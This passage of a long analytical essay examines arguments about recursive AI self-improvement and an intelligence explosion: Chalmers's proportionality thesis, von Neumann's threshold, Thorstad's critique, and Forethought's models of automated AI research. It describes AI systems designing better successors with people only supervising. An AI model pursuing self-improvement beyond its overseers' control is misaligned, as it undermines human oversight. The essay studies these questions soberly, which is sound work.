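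Yudkowsky explained this in terms of levels. Evolution shaped the brain, and the brain does the thinking. Methods such as those of science direct the thinking, which produces knowledge, and people apply that knowledge to particular problems. A change at an early level affects every later level, and Engelbart's tools made changes at a late level. Yudkowsky wrote that "we would have had a situation on our hands" if each click of the mouse had instead raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

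If the thinker can be redesigned as well, no block of hours remains beyond improvement. Each gain may also produce a larger share of its own size in further gains, because a better thinker might find improvements that the previous one missed. If that share rose from a tenth to nine tenths in the example, the total gain would rise from 11 percent to 100 percent. If each gain led to another of the same size, every round would add another 10 percent without end, and if it led to a larger one, each round would add more than the last.

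An open design doesn't guarantee any of this. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that worked by rules of thumb and could modify them, including the rules it used for modifying rules. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Eurisko designed fleets for a war game called Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than humans or natural selection. Its progress still stalled, even though Lenat helped it prune its rules.

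Yudkowsky attributed Eurisko's fading gains to a lack of insight, meaning abstract knowledge that lets a designer skip most of the search. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, which he found quite plausible. Whichever explanation is correct, Eurisko's gains faded even though it had no fixed part comparable to a human brain. So a system needs to be good at finding improvements as well as free to make them.

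People no longer do all the thinking in the loop, since AI now finishes some research and development tasks with people only supervising. Developers can replace this AI with a better model, while Engelbart had no such way to improve his programmers' thinking. His experience is therefore a weaker guide to AI than it was in 2008.

### Whether society already improves itself

In the same exchange, Hanson asked why only changes to the mind's own design should count as "recursive". Many important innovations let people deliberately change something they previously had to accept, and each new thing they can change makes it easier to improve the rest. Farming, industry and computers would all qualify. On this view, humanity has long been improving itself through its culture and economy, and self-improving AI would be one more case.

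Hanson later made a version of this argument against Chalmers, who had argued that superintelligence will probably arrive within centuries unless something prevents it. As Chalmers reports the objection, this conclusion is too weak to be significant, because intelligence is already growing from other causes, such as cultural development and the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade. Given enough time, either would raise intelligence to any level.

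Chalmers replied that Hanson had left out how long the growth would take. At three IQ points a decade, the Flynn effect would add 90 points in 300 years, which would be extraordinary but far less than the human-to-mouse gap that Chalmers's definition of superintelligence requires. He granted that culture and the economy might be more powerful, but Hanson himself had observed that the intelligence of human communities took the last 100,000 years to grow by the size of that gap. Hanson expected today's faster growth, together with the Flynn effect, to produce a similar increase within centuries, and Chalmers found no argument for so large a speed-up.

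In the 2008 debate, Hanson estimated that farming raised growth rates by a factor of about a hundred, which gives his position some support. Another jump of that size would shorten 100,000 years to 1,000. But that is still longer than Chalmers's few centuries, and it assumes that a community's intelligence rises in step with its economy, which is doubtful. Chalmers has the stronger argument about speed, though his reply doesn't address Hanson's other point, that self-reinforcing improvement is old and ordinary.

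People have kept improving their tools for thousands of years, which may seem to conflict with the sum that stops at 11 percent. They could do so partly because each generation brought in more people, land and fuel from outside the loop, much as Ashby's crane driver draws on coal. New discoveries also opened up kinds of work that earlier toolmakers could not have attempted. Human brains still did the designing throughout, so premise 1 supports the claim that people can do more and more with the intelligence they have. Premise 2 needs evidence that people can build something that takes over the designer's part of the work. AI systems can provide that evidence, but the history of writing, notation and the mouse cannot.

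## Whether a designer can make something more capable than itself

People have long doubted that a designer can build a machine more capable than the designer. If they are right, premise 2 holds only for intelligence up to the human level, and premise 3 loses most of its support. The AI researcher François Chollet has raised a similar doubt, claiming that nobody in history has designed anything smarter than themselves.

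### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to consider why machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring as complex as they are and, over many generations, more so. He concluded, in remarks quoted in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), that automata below a certain "minimum number of parts" can make only less complex automata. Above that threshold, they can make others of equal or higher complexity, and with the right arrangement the process can become "explosive". By complexity he meant "the potentiality to do things", however simple or intricate the object looks.

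Von Neumann never defined the threshold exactly, but he designed a machine that would be above it. The machine floats among loose parts. It has a constructor that builds whatever a coded description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller. It also carries a tape that describes all three. The controller first has the copier duplicate the tape. The constructor then follows one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller out of loose parts. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

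This design avoids an apparent regress. A machine that contained a complete plan of itself would seem to need a plan of the plan, and so on. Von Neumann's tape needs to describe only the machine, because the copier can duplicate the tape without interpreting it.

Suppose the machine also has a useful device, and the tape describes that too. The offspring inherit the device. A random change to the device's description gives them a different device, which they pass on. Damage to the description of the constructor, copier or controller leaves them unable to reproduce. If some variants survive and reproduce better than others, more capable machines can evolve.

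So no general law forces a maker to make something simpler than itself. But this doesn't settle which side of the threshold human designers are on. People are above it as organisms, since they have children as complex as themselves, but that takes no engineering skill. Von Neumann's machines improve through copying, chance and selection, none of which uses the maker's intelligence.

### The self-understanding objection

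The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested a different obstacle in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979): human brains might, simply by bad luck, be too weak to understand themselves. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2019), he has no doubt that a complete physical explanation of the brain exists, but sees a problem in translating it "into a language we ourselves can fathom".

In a passage quoted in Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes*, Hofstadter sees "no Goedelian obstacle" to eventually understanding minds, and calls it reasonable to want to know how brains in general work. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable, and some people inferred from this that a mind cannot fully understand itself.

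Yampolskiy's example of people who cannot make sense of their own DNA fits Hofstadter's worry. Yampolskiy calls the obstacle to self-understanding a "complexity barrier".

Hofstadter's and Yampolskiy's points about how little people understand limit what people can build only if building an intelligence requires understanding one. The engineer Igor Aleksander claimed that it does, arguing in a response to Chalmers that designing a system with greater than human intelligence takes complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. His claim is open to challenge even if Hofstadter and Yampolskiy are right.

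### Designing without understanding

Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) suggested that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program. Two years later, Ashby took up the question in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He used chess to ask more generally whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it, which a famous argument for the existence of God assumes is impossible.

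According to the editor's introduction to his collected papers, Ashby held that a machine can be more capable than its designer if the designer lets it use information from its own experience. Its true designer is then the person together with the environment. For example, a chess machine could try variations on its play and keep those that win. Its maker would have to supply the rules and a way of recording results, but the machine would learn which moves are good from the games.

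In his 1956 article, Ashby answered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. He replied that medieval engineers could have argued just as plausibly that no machine worked by a man could do more work than the man put in, and the steam engine would have proved them wrong. But his amplifier of selection works only if the designer can specify what counts as success, which is easy for chess but much harder for general intelligence.

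Chalmers has two arguments that people can create human-level AI, and neither assumes that people understand their own minds. One starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without intelligence or foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. Chalmers allows several centuries for this.

But evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that any beings who ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live somewhere it did, so their own existence is little evidence about the odds. Octopuses, which became fairly intelligent along a separate line, are better evidence that it is not so hard, though not conclusive. Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in his reply to critics, partly for this reason. The argument still bears on Aleksander's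 claim, because evolution produced intelligence without any understanding, however lucky it was.

Chalmers relies more on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain close enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. If the brain is a machine and people learn to simulate it in enough detail, they will have AI. They would need to know how neurons behave and connect, but not how thought arises from them, much as von Neumann's copier can copy the tape without interpreting it. Chalmers made this point against Aleksander and added that theoretical understanding could come later, once researchers could experiment on the emulation. His "seat-of-the-pants" estimate was that the work might take a century for the cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

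But an emulation of a human brain is only as intelligent as that brain. Chalmers accepts that, beyond a certain point, more accurate emulations will not be more intelligent. Emulation might therefore let people match their own intelligence without understanding it, but it leaves open whether they can surpass it.

Machine learning gives more direct evidence. Programmers write a network with a great many adjustable numbers and choose how to score its output. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers repeatedly, in directions that tend to improve the score. Nobody picks the final values, and the programmers may not be able to explain what most of them do.

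Such a search can take far too long if the designer has to try every combination. Ashby estimated that checking every possibility for the next two moves on each side of a chess game, at a million a second, would take nearly a billion billion years. But he also saw that the search becomes far easier if the score changes smoothly with the settings, because the designer can then move towards the best values. He gave aircraft design as an example. Training a neural network relies on the same kind of smoothness.

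A result in mathematics shows how the product of such training can go beyond what its makers know. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to score the results. This resembles Ashby's plan of generating possibilities and selecting among them, but the models' proposals are much better than random guesses. The developers did not have to know the new method to build a system that found it, and they could check the answer with ordinary algebra.

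### From human level to above it

A tool that surpasses its makers at one problem is still a long way from an AI that surpasses them generally. Chalmers tries to get from human-level AI to greater-than-human AI with an argument about methods. He calls a method of producing AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. The argument runs:

1. If people produce human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
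2. If the method is extendible, they will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce greater-than-human AI.

Chalmers concludes that greater-than-human AI will follow within decades of human-level AI, unless a disaster, a lack of will or a deliberate effort prevents it.

Chalmers thinks steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition of an extendible method, so only step 1 needs defending. Biological reproduction shows that step 1 is not trivial. It reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot produce a genius by improving how they reproduce. Genetic engineering might one day change that. Brain emulation has the same limitation, but Chalmers expects it would help researchers find an extendible method. For instance, they could run emulated scientists on faster hardware or experiment with changes to the simulated brains.

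For other routes to AI, Chalmers argues from experience with software. Programmers can improve almost every program ever written, and developers who have a learning algorithm can usually improve it or train it for longer. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, as summarised on LessWrong, point out that an AI could also get more computing power and faster communication, and that people could copy and edit it. Some of these advantages would make an AI faster or more numerous without making it more intelligent in Chalmers's sense, since he does not count speed alone as intelligence. He grants that the distinction may matter little in practice, because a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond any person, even if it were only faster.

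The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that the step from human-level to greater-than-human AI needs only a small, finite extension. But that extension may not be small, because Chalmers defines human-level AI by the average person and greater-than-human AI by the most intelligent person. A method could take AI somewhat above average ability and then improve it no further. The method would be extendible by his definition, but step 3 would still be false.

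### A limit exactly at our own level

Chalmers allows that an opponent could resist the argument in other ways. People might already be as intelligent as anything can be. They might be at a local peak, where any small change would make them less intelligent. Or they might be able to create intelligence up to exactly their own level but no higher. He finds none of these very plausible, but does not claim to have ruled them out.

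Human intelligence is unlikely to be the highest possible. McDermott himself thought it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed to sustain a civilisation were also the maximum possible, and Chalmers adds that evolution is unlikely to have reached the upper limit only recently. Human intelligence is also unlikely to be a local peak, where no small change would increase it, because a mind can vary in so many ways that at least one small change would probably be an improvement. A designer, unlike evolution, can also go straight to a promising design that is quite different from the current one.

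The third possibility is harder to dismiss because it concerns what people can make, not what can exist. As long as nobody has built human-level AI, the limit could lie anywhere below that level, so a person who expects the effort to fail need not believe in a coincidence. Only the claim that people can reach their own level but go no further requires one. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range fifty times as wide as the range of human ability. The chance that it falls within the human range is then one in fifty. This calculation assumes that the limit is unrelated to the level of human ability.

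That assumption could fail. If developers train a system only to imitate human writing, it learns less and less as its output approaches that target, though it may still know more than any single writer because it learns from all of them. If people score its work by reading it, they cannot reward an improvement they fail to recognise. Either way, progress could slow near the human level because the method depends on human writing or human judgment.

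Neither reason applies when success can be measured without human judgement. Anyone can count the multiplications in AlphaEvolve's method, and the rules of chess determine the winner even if no spectator understands the moves. It is therefore more plausible that AI would stop near the human level in abilities that only people can judge than in those with an independent test. AI design partly has such a test, because developers can measure how a new model does on a set of tasks, although the tasks may leave out much of what they care about.

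Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, argued that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence, because a machine that can compute only what a Turing machine can compute cannot create one that computes more. This argument fails for much the same reason as Yampolskiy's appeal to the Church-Turing thesis. As Chalmers answered, computational class does not determine how intelligent something is, since mice and Einstein both fall in the Turing class.

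### The proposed introspection threshold

Even if people can build an AI better than themselves without self-understanding, that AI might need self-understanding to build a better one in turn. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed that language models face such a threshold, modelled on von Neumann's threshold for self-reproduction. They replace self-reproduction, which is of little interest for software, with "introspection", a system's ability to simulate its own operations and use the results to decide what to change.

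Their formal model is a program that can recover its own complete source code, e, and computes a successor, e′:

e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

Here f_T simulates the program for at most T steps, V evaluates the simulated run, and M changes the code based on the evaluation. The simulation needs a time limit because some programs never stop. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem implying that some programs can use their own source code. Such a program can store a description of itself and expand it, much as von Neumann's machine does with its tape.

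Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this architecture. They prove the narrower result that a program of this kind can eventually turn itself into any other program. In the proof, the program tries every possible string in order, with an evaluator that accepts everything. This is rather like Ashby's air molecules, which spell out every equation if one waits long enough. Trying every string of 73 binary digits at a billion per second would take about 300,000 years. The theorem shows that the system can reach any program in principle, but gives no reason to think it will find a better one.

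Another theorem shows that the architecture is necessary for any finite system that can work out and make any chosen edit to any part of itself, and that gets none of its code from outside. Such a system could choose the edit that changes nothing, which would require it to write out its entire code. It must therefore contain a description of itself and something to interpret that description.

These two conditions are demanding. An AI can make some useful edits without being able to make every possible one. Developers can also give an AI its own code to read, in which case the theorem does not apply. Zhang and colleagues regard such a system as still dependent on outside help, which is fair if the question is whether it could improve alone. But recursive self-improvement in the broad sense can involve people, and the successor can be a different system. The theorem also leaves out blind changes,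 which Zhang and colleagues place below the threshold, even though blind changes combined with selection produced human intelligence.

They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether it is an improvement. The same holds for human programmers, who get by with testing each change for a limited time.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed other researchers' experiments on current language models, without running any of their own, and found only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge. In one cited study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models predicted their own judgements of grammar no better than a similar model did. A language model also cannot read itself in full, because its weights, the numbers set by training, take up far more space than the text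 it can handle at once.

The evidence makes it doubtful that today's language models could completely redesign themselves unaided, but it has much less bearing on whether they could help design and train a different system. Humans could not completely redesign themselves either, since they cannot read out or rewrite the workings of their own brains, yet they have built language models.

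## Whether better thinkers are better designers of thinkers

An AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work will produce a still better AI only if its ability carries over to designing AI. Walsh doubts that it would. His "meta-intelligence" argument, which he counts among the strongest against a singularity, is that its proponents confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence.

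### Walsh's evidence and Yampolskiy's reply

Walsh takes some of his evidence from machine learning. By 2015 deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had greatly improved speech recognition and several other skills, largely through more data and bigger networks. But no speech recogniser had improved deep learning, and people worked out every improvement to the algorithms. Walsh sees no reason to expect that a system that learns to understand texts or prove mathematical identities could also improve the learning algorithm it runs on.

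He finds the same pattern in people, who can improve at a particular task much more easily than at learning itself. Average IQ scores have risen only slowly (the Flynn effect), and raising one's own IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago. If more intelligent people were better at raising intelligence, raising one's own IQ should have become easier.

Neither example tests the most important case, in which a system works on the design of AI. A speech recogniser turns sound into text, so its failure to contribute to deep learning is unsurprising. That failure shows that being good at a task does not automatically make a system good at improving AI. But AI research is also a task, developers can train a system to do it, and AI systems already do part of it. The IQ scores are more relevant, because people do try to become cleverer. But people have had to do so without changing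 the design of their brains, a restriction that an AI's designers do not face.

Walsh also picks an odd passage to attack. He quotes Chalmers's claim that after machine learning has produced an AI, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm". Chalmers is explaining there how people could extend their method from human-level AI to something better. Machines take over the designing at a later stage of his argument, which rests on a different assumption.

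Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that a superintelligence, by definition, beats people in every domain, including computer science and AI research, so it could improve its successor up to whatever limits physics and theory impose. Like Good, he defines the machine as having the disputed ability. He also assumes that further improvement is possible. He admits that this is speculation and calls Walsh's objection "probably the strongest" of the six.

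Yampolskiy had earlier made a similar distinction himself. A system that buys more memory performs better, but it does not become better at improving itself. To do that, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

The reply does show that an AI can get better at improving AI as it gets better at other tasks, but not by how much. An AI could be slightly better than people at AI research, make a slightly better successor, and start a chain of ever smaller improvements. To argue for an intelligence explosion, a proponent has to specify how much better a designer becomes with each gain in intelligence.

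### Chalmers's induction

Chalmers does specify this. He calls the first AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human AI₁, and its creator AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ. Each later AI counts as the next in the chain only if the previous one created it and it is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. Chalmers then argues:

1. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there is an AI₁.
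2. For every n above 0, if AIₙ exists, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, unless something stops AIₙ from using its abilities.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be superintelligence.

It follows that greater-than-human AI will lead to superintelligence unless something intervenes.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 3 could fail if repeated increases of δ never added up to superintelligence. Chalmers prevents this by treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times.

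By definition, AIₙ is at least δ more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁. Step 2 needs the substantive assumption that this enables AIₙ to create something at least δ more intelligent than anything AIₙ₋₁ could create. Since AIₙ₋₁ created AIₙ, it follows that AIₙ can create something at least δ more intelligent than itself, which is AIₙ₊₁.

This reasoning assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of AI, not for every possible mind, and only over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

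A journal published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. He called it "a mild disappointment" that none concentrated on this thesis, since he thought the success of his arguments might largely depend on it. Drew McDermott came close when he objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because every increase must be at least δ. This keeps the argument valid, but McDermott's series is still a reason to doubt that each AI will be able to make the next increase.

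A teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley suggested a parallel argument that shows the gap. Suppose people could train a superteacher who surpassed every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Yet teachers have trained teachers for centuries without such an explosion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain may eventually bring diminishing returns. The two arguments have the same form, so a proponent who argues that designing AI is different needs to give a reason.

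### How the thesis could fail

Chalmers names three possible causes of failure: an upper limit to intelligence, diminishing returns, and a weak correlation between intelligence and design ability.

An upper limit on intelligence would matter if it lay close to the human level. A limit at twice human intelligence, for example, would leave room for only seven successive gains of 10 percent. Chalmers thinks a limit near the human level is unlikely, but Walsh sees just as little reason to place it far above. He gives Dunbar's number, the observed limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in human social groups, as an example of a limit that emerges from complexity rather than from a law of physics.

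With diminishing returns, everything depends on how quickly the gains shrink. In Chalmers's example, a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Together these give

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The chain therefore levels off about 21 percent above its starting point, and 18 of those 21 points come from the first three generations. If every generation instead gains 10 percent, as it would under the proportionality thesis, the chain passes 100 times its starting point after 49 generations (1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107).

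Yampolskiy points out that growth can continue without limit even if each gain is smaller than the last. The terms of the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, keep getting smaller, but their sum grows beyond any limit. Intelligence also grows this way if the nth gain is 10/n percent, which gives gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. The table gives the level that each pattern reaches, as a multiple of the starting level.

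| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.6 | about 13,800 | no limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 | 1.67 | no limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Intelligence can grow without limit and still grow very slowly. If the nth generation is 10/n percent more intelligent than the one before it, intelligence takes more than 600 generations to double and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to rise a hundredfold. At one generation a second, the hundredfold rise would take about two trillion years, more than a hundred times the age of the universe.

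A larger first gain changes this a lot. If the first generation gains 100 percent and the next ones gain 50 percent, 33.3 percent, 25 percent and so on, intelligence after n generations is n + 1 times its starting level, and reaches a hundredfold after 99. Yampolskiy is therefore right that diminishing returns do not rule out superintelligence. But intelligence grows by the same amount each generation, so this is not an explosion unless the generations also become shorter.

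The patterns differ in their reproduction number, which here is the ratio of each percentage gain to the one before. When the gains halve, it is 0.5. Under the proportionality thesis, it is at least 1. With gains of 10/n percent, it is always below 1 but approaches 1, so the hundredth gain is 99 percent as large as the ninety-ninth. These gains shrink slowly enough that their total has no limit.

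### A version without "intelligence"

A more intelligent system might also be no better at design. Chalmers warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, and some critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers therefore restates the argument in terms of two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, so a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is a capacity that people care about for its own sake, such as the ability to do science. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning ability.

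To make this exact, let G(x) be the amount of the capacity that system x has, and G′(x) the largest amount that x could give to a system it creates. The argument needs people to be able to create a system with more G than they have:

G′(people) > G(people)

It also needs the following to hold for any two systems a and b in the chain, where a has more G than b:

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

This inequality is the proportionality thesis applied to G. If people create a system with 1.1 times their own G, that system can create one with at least 1.1 times its own, and so on.

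H can follow G much more loosely, as long as any desired level of H comes with some sufficiently high level of G. If G grows by 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold increase in G takes 49 generations. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, it takes 73. H can even be something the designers lack. Chalmers doubts that better designers would be happier, but thinks they might be better at creating happy systems.

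This version avoids part of Walsh's objection. It doesn't require skill at recognising speech or proving theorems to make a system a better designer, as long as one capacity amplifies itself. But it is hard to name such a capacity with confidence. A person who programs 10 percent better may write programs that run 10 percent faster, but it doesn't follow that those programs can write better programs. Chalmers has shown that a self-amplifying capacity would grow explosively if nothing interfered, but we need experiments to find out whether any real capacity amplifies itself.

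### Thorstad's case against the thesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the thesis neglected by Chalmers's commentators. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above that of people. He considers this claim extraordinary and thinks it deserves little credence without equally strong evidence.

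Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy catches come first, and later ones take longer. After adjusting for inflation, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but research productivity in the field fell eighteen-fold, so companies had to put in far more labour and money.

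Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not stop discoveries from getting harder to make, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from the researcher. But in Chalmers's chain, each discovery also makes the researcher more capable. The thesis can hold if the researcher improves at least as fast as discoveries become harder. Figures on drugs and transistors do not show whether this would happen, because they come from researchers whose tools kept improving while their brains stayed much the same.

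A single obstacle could also slow the process, as the human brain did in Engelbart's loop. Physical limits could slow it too, since the best transistors are already only about ten atoms across.

Thorstad also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and in tasks such as predicting the weather. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million from 1972 to 2022. Thorstad asks whether anyone believes computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

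Chess ratings are weaker evidence against exponential growth in intelligence than they seem. On the usual Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred. A linear rise in the rating therefore means an exponential rise in the expected ratio of scores. Thorstad invites proponents to supply a measure that has grown exponentially, and this ratio is one, though it is doubtful that it measures intelligence better than the rating does. The proportionality thesis has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

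His most direct criticism is of Chalmers's evidence for the thesis. Chalmers expects 10 percent gains in intelligence-related capacities to bring breakthroughs, and therefore next-generation gains well above 10 percent. In support, he compares Turing with an average human. He thinks they differ relatively little in design capacity, but that this led to the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance".

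Thorstad replies that this is one observation from one moment, and at most supports the thesis for that period. He allows that the thesis may have held at some point in the history of AI, but denies that it will keep holding through many rounds of self-improvement. Turing worked when computing was new, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries or run into bottlenecks, so his case is especially unlikely to reveal diminishing returns.

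The example also mixes up intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers. Chalmers could drop intelligence and speak only of design ability, as he does with G. But then Turing's machines would need design ability, and it is not obvious that they had any. It is also not obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, since his designs are evidence that it was large.

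These objections are convincing. The inequality for G compares what two designers can pass on to their products, and Turing's computers passed nothing on. But how much it matters that the evidence is local depends on the length of the chain. If each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, the thesis has to hold 49 times to produce a hundredfold increase. If each generation doubles the last, it has to hold only seven times. In that case, evidence about a few generations would cover much of the chain, provided it came from AI systems that design AI.

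### Replies to Thorstad

A reader commenting on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, objected that growth can accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. This happens when the AI systems' research output grows faster than the difficulty. The objection is mathematically correct, so even if ideas become harder to find, it does not by itself follow that the gains will fade. Diminishing returns are only one of several reasons for doubt in Thorstad's paper.

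Another reader asked why the growth would have to last, when a few days of explosion might be enough. Someone replied in the thread that accelerating growth which soon stops resembles human population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Duration is a poor test, though, because the chain needs a certain number of gains of a certain size, and the proportionality thesis doesn't depend on how long they take.

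In a fuller reply, *rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is easier to defend but nearly as worrying for safety. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad dismissed talk of a "weak" hypothesis as a retreat. He said its supporters no longer claim that growth will accelerate or that AI will end up orders of magnitude above people. He called the weak hypothesis an entirely different claim that needed a separate discussion.

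Thorstad is right about the proportionality thesis. If AI can become dangerous without accelerating growth, the thesis matters less for safety but is no more likely to be true. In the same interview, he agreed with Chalmers that problems with the word "intelligence" do not defeat the argument, since one could restate it using an average of many reasoning tests.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend strong growth, using data on progress in machine learning. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the kind of comparison involved. It estimates how fast AI software has improved and how fast the research effort behind it has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, and finds that the software has probably improved faster. Suppose, then, that doubling the research effort eventually more than doubles the efficiency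 of the software. If AI does all the research and its effort rises in step with the software, each doubling of the software leads to more than another doubling, so progress speeds up even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

Forethought's *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that the amount of thinking that goes into AI research is proportional to the level of the software. This assumption is related to Chalmers's thesis, but it is easier to believe in one respect. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, and no copy has to be a better thinker than before.

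But doubling the number of copies may not double the research output. A critic of *rebooting the singularity* objected that two copies of one AI are not like two researchers with different training and ideas. In reply, one of its authors imagined copying Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. Her copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, while a laboratory that kept hiring people would have to accept weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a few Avas would increase output roughly in proportion, but expected a company made up entirely of Avas to share all her blind spots. The reply is probably right about a small number of copies, but the model requires the same to be true over many doublings, and the thought experiment gives much less support for that.

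More thinking may also be of limited use without more computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes AI research as needing both, because each idea has to be tested by training models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that allowing for this cuts the returns to research effort to about a third. Doubling effort alone would then less than double the software, and the gains would fade. The best empirical reply to Thorstad therefore depends on an assumption about how far thought can replace computing power.

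### Measuring the link directly

These estimates mostly show what happens when more people of similar ability work on AI, but the proportionality thesis is about what happens when the designer gets better. To test it, researchers could give several AI models of different strength the same computers, data, time and existing training method, and ask each to design the best successor it could. The researchers would then train all the successors at the same size and set them the same design task.

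The results would give an estimate of G and G′ for each model. If one model is 10 percent better at design than another, and its successor is at least 10 percent better at design than the other's successor, the thesis holds over that range. Comparing models of widely different strength over several generations would show whether the ratio falls as models improve. Exam scores would not be enough, because a successor could be better at mathematics but no better at designing AI.

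The test also needs a unit for design ability. One candidate is how much less computing power a new training method designed by the model needs to reach a given level of performance. A method that needs half the computing power would then count as twice as good, regardless of anyone's views on intelligence. The scale is still a choice, but researchers could make it before seeing the results.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes studies that would help to separate the causes. Giving research projects randomly sized computing budgets would show how much of their progress comes from computing power and how much from thinking. Isolating the role of data would show whether apparent advances in algorithms really come from better training material. Studies at different scales would show whether an improvement found on small models also works on large ones. This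 matters because few laboratories could afford to train a full-sized successor for every model in the comparison.

In Conitzer's small trial, a single AI system trained a much weaker language model using very little computing power. Repeating the trial with a weaker and a stronger AI designer under the same limits would give a first, rough value for the ratio that Chalmers had to assume.

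## Whether humans are above the threshold, and which humans

No experiment has yet shown how much a system's design ability improves as it becomes more intelligent. Another approach is to look for a level of general ability that allows unlimited improvement, and to ask whether people have reached it. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the AI writer John Storrs Hall took this approach and found that the answer may depend on whether "people" means one average person or a community of researchers.

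### Improvement without limit

Hall uses "universality" for the level at which a learning program can improve itself without limit. He borrowed the word from the theory of computation, but his universality is far more demanding than Turing's.

Suppose people build an AI that is their equal. That AI could build its own equal, and the chain could continue forever without any member being better than the first. Building human-level AI would therefore not show that either people or the AI had reached universality. Hall drew this distinction nine years before Walsh made a similar one.

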